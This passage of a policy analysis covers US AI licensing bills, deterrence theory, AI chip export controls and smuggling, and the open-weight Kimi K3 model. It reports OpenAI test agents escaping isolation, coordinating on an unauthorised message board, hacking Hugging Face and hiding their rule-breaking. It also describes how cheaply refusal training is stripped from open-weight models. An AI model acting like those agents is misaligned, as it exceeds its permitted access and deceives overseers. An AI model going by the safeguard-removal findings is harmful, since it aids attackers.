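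Unlike Sanders and Casar's bill, four others before Congress would not make developers get permission before they build. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three of them, none of which had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so it limits release rather than training. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which would restrain building without deciding who may do it. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety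 standards. The fourth bill, Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from September 2025, is mainly about testing. Developers would have to join an Energy Department programme and disclose internal materials such as code and training data, according to LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*.

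### Certainty and severity

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic model of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). A person breaks the law if the gain is greater than the expected penalty, which is

expected penalty = chance of punishment × severity

Suppose a developer could make $3 million by secretly training a forbidden model, and would give up $1 million to avoid each year in prison. With a 10% chance of conviction, a 20-year sentence has an expected cost of 0.1 × $20 million, or $2 million, so the developer still expects to come out $1 million ahead. Doubling either the chance of conviction to 20% or the sentence to 40 years raises the expected cost to $4 million, which is enough to deter the developer.

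In practice, doubling the sentence deters less than doubling the chance of conviction, partly because people care less about the distant future. Suppose each year in prison matters 10% less to the developer than the year before. Then 20 years count as much as 8.8 immediate years, and 40 years as much as 9.9. At a 10% chance of conviction, doubling the 20-year sentence raises the expected cost only from $0.88 million to $0.99 million, whereas doubling the chance raises it to $1.76 million. Even an endless sentence would count for no more than ten immediate years, or $1 million at a 10% chance, so no prison term could deter this developer unless the chance of conviction rose. For a 20-year sentence to deter them, that chance would have to reach about 35%.

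Research on ordinary crime supports the same conclusion. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed it in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the chance of being caught deters much more than the length of the sentence. Lengthening sentences that were already long had at most a modest effect. He found good evidence that raising the chance of being caught deters crime, for example by concentrating police on the streets with the most crime, but much less evidence that raising the chance of prison after an arrest does.

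Offenders in Florida face much harsher punishment once they turn 18, so if severity strongly deterred them, crime would drop sharply at that birthday. Lee and McCrary (2017), in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison*, found a drop of only about 2%. Helland and Tabarrok (2007), in *Does Three Strikes Deter?*, found a larger effect from a California law that threatened people with two serious convictions with 25 years to life for a third felony. The law reduced arrests in that group by 17 to 20%. Severe sentences can therefore deter some crime, but even a possible life sentence did not prevent most of the arrests.

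Making punishment more certain does not always reduce crime either. Under Hawaii's HOPE programme, people on probation spent a few days in jail for every failed drug test or missed appointment, and reoffending fell. But when Lattimore and colleagues tested the approach at four other sites, it did no better overall than ordinary probation (*Outcome Findings from the HOPE Demonstration Field Experiment*, 2016).

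Most of this research concerns theft, violence and drugs, and executives with lawyers may weigh the risk of punishment more carefully than teenage offenders do. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) reviewed studies of corporate crime and found no clear effect from punitive laws alone, but a consistent one from combining several measures, such as inspections and penalties. On this evidence, the new department's ability to monitor developers would matter more than whether the maximum sentence was ten or twenty years.

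### Whom the threat would reach

A company planning a large training run has the most reason to fear detection, because any of its engineers could report it. Some probably would, since several current employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Prison terms also give managers a personal reason for caution that company fines do not, because shareholders ultimately pay the fines.

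The threat of dissolving the company is less convincing. In 2002 US prosecutors charged the accounting firm Arthur Andersen with obstructing justice, and the firm collapsed. It had employed about 28,000 people in the United States, most of whom had no part in the offence, and the Supreme Court later overturned its conviction. Prosecutors would hesitate to do the same to an AI company that millions of customers and many pension funds depended on. If managers expect this, the bill's harshest penalty may deter them less than a milder one that prosecutors would readily use.

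Deterrence also weakens when a developer expects to win. Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Somebody who believes this may also believe that success would put them beyond punishment, because they would be too powerful or too useful to prosecute. Let w be the chance they give themselves of such a success. The penalty then matters to them only if they fail, so its expected value shrinks to

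(1 − w) × chance of punishment × severity

At w = 50% the expected punishment falls by half, and at w = 90% it falls by nine-tenths, while the expected prize grows. A longer sentence does little to deter this developer. Inspectors who can stop the training run before it finishes are a much stronger deterrent because they lower w.

Deterring a developer who sincerely believes their system is safe is a different problem. The unilateralist's curse suggests that the person who goes ahead is likely to be the one with the lowest estimate of the risk. It helps that the bill does not make punishment depend on actual harm. But a developer who honestly thinks that a model falls short of superintelligence, and has none of the listed traits, expects no punishment for building it and may not be reckless in law. The limit of 10^25 operations is harder to misjudge, because a developer who disagrees with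 the government about whether a model is dangerous can still know that the training run is too big.

Whether prison terms deter hobbyists depends almost entirely on the chance of detection. The bill would make it a crime to possess a model with a listed trait, including a downloaded copy of an open-weight one. Suppose 100,000 people keep such a copy, and the government convicts 50 of them and gives each the full 20 years. Each person then has a 0.05% chance of conviction and an expected penalty of less than four days in prison (0.0005 × 20 years). Some people would still delete the file because keeping it was illegal, and websites in the United States would stop offering it. Downloading would become less common, but anyone determined to get the model could do so from a website abroad or from a friend.

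Criminal groups have already accepted a risk of prison. In the United States, fraud committed over the internet can carry 20 years by itself, so a similar sentence for the AI they use to commit it would deter them less than it would a law-abiding person. No sentence would deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, but the law could still help stop these people if it let the police arrest them for possessing or training a model before any attack.

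Foreign states are beyond the reach of US courts. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and none has stood trial. Prosecutors can do more about people who help a foreign project, such as by smuggling chips to it from the United States, but the engineers and officials who run it are safe from arrest as long as they stay at home. The bill relies entirely on diplomacy and export controls to stop them.

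### The licensed developer

The incident that Sanders cited most prominently involved OpenAI, which would be among the first to apply for a charter, rather than any of these outlaws. In July 2026 the company was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools, when it lost control of them. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the agents had also accessed four other services.

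METR investigated the incident and reported its findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test would score them. According to Axios, they acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules, and tried to hide it. Senator Sanders's office said OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Meta disclosed one.

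These cases are strong evidence that the danger does not come only from people who ignore the law. OpenAI had a safety staff, was testing the models before release and did not intend the attack. A rule that allowed only companies like it to build frontier models would not have prevented the incident. It might even have made a similar one more harmful, if it had left other organisations without equally good AI to defend themselves. But the agents did not cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI could stop and study them because it still controlled the computers they ran on. Somebody who had downloaded a model's weights might not stop or study agents that behaved this way.

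The bill's effect would have depended on when it came into force. If that had happened before OpenAI trained those models, the pause would have forbidden the training, which almost certainly used more than 10^25 operations. OpenAI would probably have obeyed, since a company of its size could hardly have hidden the work. If the bill had come into force after the models existed, its ban on systems that can hack into computers would have applied to them, but OpenAI was running the test partly to find out how well they could hack.

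After the pause, a chartered OpenAI could have run much the same test. The department would have seen its plans and might have insisted on better isolation or on having inspectors present. The MONITOR Act mainly requires approval before public release, which would have come too late because the agents escaped while the models were still inside the company. Sanders and Casar's bill is better suited to this kind of accident because it covers internal use and would have the department monitor models at every stage.

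The prison terms would have had a weaker effect. Agents cannot be imprisoned, so the threat has to influence the managers who decide how to contain them. To convict a manager over the July incident, a prosecutor would probably have had to show that the manager knew of a serious risk of escape and ignored it. That would be easier to show after another such incident, now that three companies have published accounts of their own. Meanwhile, California sued OpenAI under existing law in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

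Long prison sentences could also make such accidents harder to discover. The public learned of the July attack because OpenAI disclosed it, and a manager facing 20 years in prison would have had a strong reason to keep quiet. US aviation regulators deal with a similar problem by waiving penalties for many pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Government evaluators inside the company, as in the SAFE AI Act, would also help, because they could report an escape themselves.

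## US export controls on AI chips and the smuggling that followed

American courts cannot reach the engineers and officials who run a foreign AI project, but those people still need chips. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best AI chips out of China through export controls, which bar sending goods or technology to certain foreign recipients without permission. Smugglers have moved chips there anyway. Estimates range from a few hundred thousand to about two million smuggled chips.

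### Why governments chose chips

A frontier model needs data, training methods and chips. Data and methods spread as files, in published papers and with staff who change jobs, but chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and a handful of companies such as AMD and Google design most of the rest. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones. It prints the finest circuit patterns with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells.

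A government with influence over these companies can largely decide which countries get AI chips. The US rules cover chips made in Taiwan because they apply to foreign products that depend on American technology or software, as almost every advanced chip does. ASML has never shipped an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, because the Dutch government, under US pressure, did not renew a licence it had granted in 2018 for such a sale. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines, and many of its AI chips are faulty. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis attributes the faults partly to the controls.

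Chips are also bulky in the numbers that training requires. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms. Doing 10^26 operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s, which would fill more than 3,600 such servers. That many servers would be hard to hide in one building, but smugglers can move them a few pallets at a time.

### Four years of rules and workarounds

The first rule, in October 2022, required a licence for chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 that exchanged data more slowly to stay legal. In October 2023, the Commerce Department extended the restrictions to the H800 by judging chips mainly on computing speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, with about 15% of the H100's computing speed, and China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, according to Epoch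 AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In April 2025, the department required a licence for the H20 as well. It relented in July, but the Chinese government then restricted H20 imports.

In January 2026 the Trump administration went further and allowed case-by-case sales of the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million by then, nearly three times Nvidia's reported inventory. But by November Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China and was telling investors to expect no revenue there, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

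Smugglers usually buy through a third country, so the government has also tried to limit sales elsewhere. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let most countries, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, each import the equivalent of roughly 50,000 H100s between 2025 and 2027, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025). Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The replacement requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

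Congress may soon tighten the controls again. In early December its leaders agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would ban, for at least 18 months, sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwells, the generation after the H200. The Match Act would press allies to restrict the sale of chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would require exporters to track where their chips are.

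### How many chips got through

Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun after the October 2023 rule. In *Written Testimony* to a House committee, Allen reported hearing from industry sources that large H100 smuggling operations were running by early 2024. That year, journalists at The Information interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, and each network had evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

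Since nobody can count smuggled chips directly, Epoch AI, a research group, estimated the total from both the supply and demand sides. It measured in H100-equivalents, so one of Nvidia's newer B200 chips counts as about 2.5 H100s.

Epoch based its estimate of smuggling on a dozen publicly alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which together involved about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Roughly nine-tenths of that comes from two cases, the Super Micro prosecution and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company whose data centres, according to Bloomberg, held tens of thousands fewer chips than it had imported. Epoch assumes that between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips were smuggled, and between half and all of the Super Micro ones. It then subtracts about a fifth for mistaken allegations and assumes that the known cases are about a quarter of all smuggling. Taking the midpoint of each range reduces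 the 280,000 to about 190,000, subtracting a fifth leaves about 150,000, and dividing by a quarter gives about 600,000. Epoch's full simulation, which draws random values from each range many times, has a median of 530,000.

To estimate smuggling from the Chinese end, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips, and added about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave a median estimate of 700,000 by the end of 2025. Combining this with its other estimate, Epoch concluded with 90% confidence that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and the upper figure more than half.

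The estimate depends most on the share of smuggling that is discovered. If that share is 80% instead of a quarter, the rough calculation above gives fewer than 200,000, and if it is 10%, about 1.5 million. Epoch chose its figure partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is a weak basis, though it is hard to think of a better one.

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone (CNAS, *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China*, 2025). Epoch gives their central figure as 140,000. Part of their evidence came from three Chinese online marketplaces, where they found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s if the sellers were telling the truth (CNAS 2025),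 but they called this data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch took its method of counting dealers from Grunewald and Fist, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker confirmation than it would be if the methods were independent.

Customs records are more independent evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is large, though countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the gap would equal roughly 180,000 H100-equivalents moving through Malaysia alone.

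The highest estimate, from SemiAnalysis in November 2026, put the restricted Nvidia hardware in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts of electrical power. SemiAnalysis did not publish a number of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* divided that figure by the power rating of each chip to get 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s. But a working server also powers memory, networking and fans. If SemiAnalysis counted these, each H200 would account for about 1.4 kilowatts and the total would be about 1.1 million H200s, which is within Epoch's range. SemiAnalysis's estimate also covers most of a year more than Epoch's.

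### The Super Micro case

The largest prosecution began in March 2026, when the US charged three people over servers from Super Micro, a Californian manufacturer that builds Nvidia's chips into complete machines. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of the company. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. Super Micro is not a defendant.

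In the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang told executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. By their account, Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its Taiwan site and delivered them to the buyer, and a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The buyer ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, or 5% of what Super Micro earned in that time, according to The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026).

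The $2.5 billion is the value of the sales. Prosecutors allege that most of it reached China, but they give a specific amount only for a few weeks in April and May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went there.

The defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers to fool Super Micro's own auditors in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial number stickers and attach them to the dummies. Surveillance cameras in the warehouse filmed them.

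In October 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate the export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Sun's plea makes it very likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't prove what Liaw and Chang knew or how many servers reached China. Investigators reportedly traced servers to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which denies receiving any.

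Prosecutors did not explain in their announcement what first made them suspicious. According to Epoch, the Commerce Department had put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the buyer long before the charges became public. The warehouse films therefore probably confirmed an existing suspicion. The buyer's data centre capacity was a simpler clue. Bloomberg identified the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok, and officials said it lacked the 100 megawatts of data centre space its servers would have needed, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. All of Thailand had only a few hundred megawatts. Nvidia replied that a startup's plans for growth in a friendly country are an opportunity and no "red flag". Companies often order chips before their data centres are finished, but anyone could have checked whether OBON was building one.

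### Few inspectors, large profits

Between November 2025 and the autumn of 2026, US prosecutors announced at least seven AI chip smuggling cases against 14 people. Three of them are the Super Micro defendants. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* names four others, whom federal prosecutors charged in Florida. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* covers three more, accused of trying to send chips through Thailand. Taiwan has charged another nine people over 130 servers, 74 of which reached China. Its police discovered that scheme while investigating drug smugglers.

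The first person convicted of smuggling the chips was Alan Hao Hsu, of the Houston area, who owned a company that had been inactive for ten years. From October 2024 he used it to buy, or try to buy, $160.8 million worth of H100s and H200s. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reported that more than $50 million in wire transfers tied to China funded the scheme. Hsu described the goods on shipping papers as ordinary computer equipment. About $50 million worth reached China before agents stopped him, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. In a related investigation, an undercover agent watched workers in a New Jersey warehouse replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

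The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, had a budget of about $191 million in 2025 to cover goods ranging from aircraft parts to machine tools. The Super Micro buyer's orders were worth 13 times that budget. In 2023 the bureau had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. The most serious charge against the Super Micro defendants carries up to 20 years in prison, the same maximum as in Sanders and Casar's bill, and that penalty did not deter Sun or Hsu.

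### What the controls achieved

The controls have not kept restricted chips out of China. Some Chinese planners even seem to have relied on smugglers. The Decoder reported that Bloomberg had found plans to use more than 115,000 H100s and H200s in 39 data centres in western China, at a time when nobody could legally export those chips there. Smaller buyers have obtained them too. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips within larger contracts, according to C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks.

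Chinese buyers paid extra for the risk of smuggling, so their money bought fewer chips. In Epoch's list, one dealer sold about $180 million worth of chips for $230 million, a markup of 28%, and another sold about $50 million worth for $103 million, roughly double their value.

The controls have probably also kept China's total well below what its companies would have bought. Epoch's median estimate implies that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips, or around 9% of the world's AI computing power. That share is low partly because American companies spend more, so the orders for H200s are better evidence of the controls' effect. As soon as a legal route opened, Chinese companies reportedly asked for more than two million H200s, enough to double the country's stock and three times what smugglers had supplied in two years. Buyers often order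 more than they need in a shortage, but even half that number would exceed Epoch's median estimate for smuggling.

China's own factories have not filled the gap. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million less powerful chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. US officials estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. A later model, the 910C, has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell. Huawei makes up for this by connecting 384 of them into one system. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, that system has more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's equivalent and almost twice the computing power. A state with plenty of electricity can run such systems if it can make enough chips.

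Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has long argued that the controls push Chinese companies towards Huawei and speed up the development of Chinese chips. This argument has some merit, since a guaranteed home market helps any manufacturer. Nvidia now also says that Chinese buyers have no need to smuggle because of Huawei's progress. But buyers paid up to twice the normal price for smuggled Nvidia chips in 2024 and 2025, so they evidently did not think Huawei's were as good. If Huawei catches up, controls on chipmaking machines will become more important as controls on chips matter less.

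### Renting chips abroad

These totals exclude chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, which they could do legally for years. The Commerce Department had advised that selling computing capacity was outside its rules because nothing is shipped to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In January 2025 SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* described companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, as having unrestricted access to foreign chips through cloud companies. Developers were building about 3 gigawatts of data centres in Malaysia alone.

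A US rule of November 2026 restricts remote access to US AI chips. Data centres anywhere in the world now need a licence to give a company headquartered in China, or in another country under a US arms embargo, access to more computing power than the equivalent of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. Companies that already provide more have 90 days to get a licence.

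A cluster of 750 H100s would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations, so the limit is low enough to prevent frontier training in any one place. The rule counts linked data centres together, but a customer could still rent capacity below the limit from each of several unconnected ones. This would hardly help with training, where the chips must constantly exchange data, but it would work well for inference, because each server can process requests on its own.

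Whether to forbid Chinese developers from renting chips abroad is a harder question than whether to forbid smuggling. A data centre in Malaysia can keep records of what a customer does and cut the customer off when the US government asks, which nobody outside China can do with a chip in Xinjiang. SemiAnalysis therefore favours letting Chinese developers rent limited capacity from trusted providers under American oversight. This seems sensible if the main worry is a particular dangerous project, but less so if it is China's total computing power.

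### Could chips report where they are?

Under the Chip Security Act, the Commerce Department would require exporters of advanced chips to have a way to check where those chips are. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: inspecting the site, having the company attest to the location, or having the chip respond to a signal. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that a prohibited user had their chips (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, *UPDATE 6-US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, 2026).

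The signal method relies on the speed of light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key built into its hardware and returns. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Network delays can only make a chip seem farther away than it is. A chip that replies to a computer in Singapore within 10 milliseconds therefore cannot be in mainland China.

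A dummy server with a genuine sticker could not respond to such a signal, so this method would have been much harder to fool than the inspections in the Super Micro case. A smuggler could still disconnect the chips, and the chips might already be in China by the time anyone asked why they had stopped responding. Nvidia would at least know not to sell to that customer again. Someone would have to follow up quickly, because $510 million worth of servers allegedly moved in a few weeks. The method would also do nothing about chips already in China or those Huawei makes.

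In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do it. On 30 November Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits. A treaty limiting AI training would also need this kind of monitoring.

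### What a leak means for a state and for a small group

Leakage on this scale is enough for a large state to keep frontier projects going. At Epoch's ratio of chips to dollars, the $510 million of servers that allegedly went to China in a few weeks of 2025 would be about 29,000 H100-equivalents, the number needed for a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. The full 660,000 H100-equivalents could do about 23 such runs at once if one owner had them all in one place. In practice they are spread among many buyers, and one dealer described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips. A government could gather the scattered chips, and Chinese companies have in any case kept producing models near the frontier. The shortage of chips limits how many large projects China can run at once, how big they can be and how many people can use the results.

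Export controls sort buyers mainly by country, so they do little to keep chips from small groups. A criminal group in Ohio can buy a server of H100s or rent one by the hour without breaking any export rule. A similar group in China can buy smuggled chips from a dealer, since selling them is legal there. The price of chips keeps both groups from training a frontier model. The chips that Hsu got to China cost about $28,000 each, so 29,000 of them would cost around $800 million, excluding the building and electricity.

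A group needs far fewer chips to run a finished model than to train one. If Epoch's figure of 660,000 smuggled chips is right, catching 99% of them would still leave 6,600, enough for more than 800 servers with eight chips each. The smallest case in Epoch's list is a college student who brought in six older Nvidia chips, enough to run many open-weight models.

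## Kimi K3, a near-frontier model that anyone can download and alter

A group that cannot afford to train a frontier model can still run one if somebody else publishes the weights. On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. It was then the world's largest open-weight model, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Moonshot promised to publish the weights on 27 July (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026), and did so. The download is 1.56 terabytes (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Anyone can alter the model and run it on their own computers, according to Lv's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (2026).

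A US licensing law would not have applied to Moonshot, and a small group could afford the chips needed to run K3. The model needs three servers, each with eight H100 chips that together hold 640 gigabytes of memory. At the $28,000 per chip that Hsu's shipments cost, the 24 chips would cost about $670,000. Renting them at $3 per chip per hour would cost $72 an hour. A criminal group could afford to buy or rent them, and a hobbyist could afford to rent them for an afternoon. Training a frontier model takes more than a thousand times as many chips.

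### What K3 offers an attacker

The best evidence on K3's hacking ability is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two government bodies published it four days before the weights came out.

One part of the assessment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model has to build an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker likes, which lets the attacker take over the target. K3 scored 32%, while the leading US models scored 76%. The previous best open-weight model at hacking, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 24%. K3 never reached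 the last stage, while the leading US models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

The other part was a simulated company network of about 20 computers. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading US models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best US models completed it in six or seven.

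An attacker can try more than once, and at a one-in-ten success rate, 20 independent attempts would give an 88% chance of at least one success. On a real network, though, failed attempts may set off alarms. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for conspicuous activity, and its designers had deliberately left a way through. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gives it access and tells it to.

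K3's own safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. The US models ran with their safeguards switched off, so that refusals would not hide what they could do. The scores therefore compare abilities. The gap between what K3 and a US model would do for a criminal is smaller than the gap between 32% and 76%, because a customer who asks the public version of a US model for an exploit has to get past its safeguards first.

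The security company Irregular reached a similar verdict in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. K3 could keep track of a long attack and recover from setbacks in a set of challenges where GLM-5.2 had solved nothing, but K3 solved none of the tasks in a harder set.

K3 was the open-weight model that was best at hacking for only about a month. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks to work on safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic later ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and got a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for its own Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview was one of the two strongest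 models at hacking when it appeared in April.

### Removing the safeguards

Moonshot cannot recall copies of K3 that run on other people's computers or screen the requests sent to them. For this reason, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the risk of misuse as persistent and irreversible.

After a model is published, the main remaining safeguard is its training to refuse harmful requests. Developers usually train in refusals late in the process, when the model already has its skills, so someone can remove the refusals and keep the skills.

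Removing a model's refusals costs very little. In *Badllama 3* (2024), Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research removed them from Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama 3 in half an hour on a single chip. K3 has 40 times as many weights. If the work grows in proportion, it would take about 20 chip-hours, or $60 at the rental price above, and even ten times that cost would not stop a hobbyist. More recent tests suggest that larger and better models are no harder to alter. Anthropic's researchers weakened the refusals of GLM-5.3 in 2026, and the altered model could still do most of what it did before, according to Kumari. Anthropic sells closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this result, but the public record of altered models supports it.

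Most people who want an altered model can download one that someone else has made. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) found 8,608 entries on public websites for open-weight models that had been modified to refuse less. Many are repackaged copies of others, so there are fewer distinct models. Sokhansanj tested 20 of them with harmful requests, such as for election disinformation and instructions for crimes. The altered models complied with 80% of the requests on average, and unaltered ones with 19%. More than half of the entries were in a format suited to ordinary home computers. A few uploaders accounted for most of the downloads. A website could make altered models harder to find by removing those accounts, but it could not delete the copies people already have.

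Some recent models refuse so little that they hardly need altering. Irregular gave Z.ai's unaltered GLM-5.3 model 13 realistic attack scenarios, and it refused none and completed three, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but usually complied when the testers asked again. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that within days of GLM-5.2's release in June, hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could bypass its limits.

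Safeguards on closed models can fail too. AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested, but they became much harder to bypass in the two years to December 2025, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI saw less progress in protecting open-weight models.

### Leaving dangerous material out

Since refusals are so easy to remove, researchers have looked for protection that survives changes to the weights. One approach is to train a model so that further training fails to bring back the harmful behaviour. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported a method that withstood hundreds of steps (individual adjustments of the weights) of such training. Later that year, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) tested the method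 and found that small changes to the attack were enough to defeat it. An attacker with a copy of the weights can keep trying variations, and the developer cannot respond.

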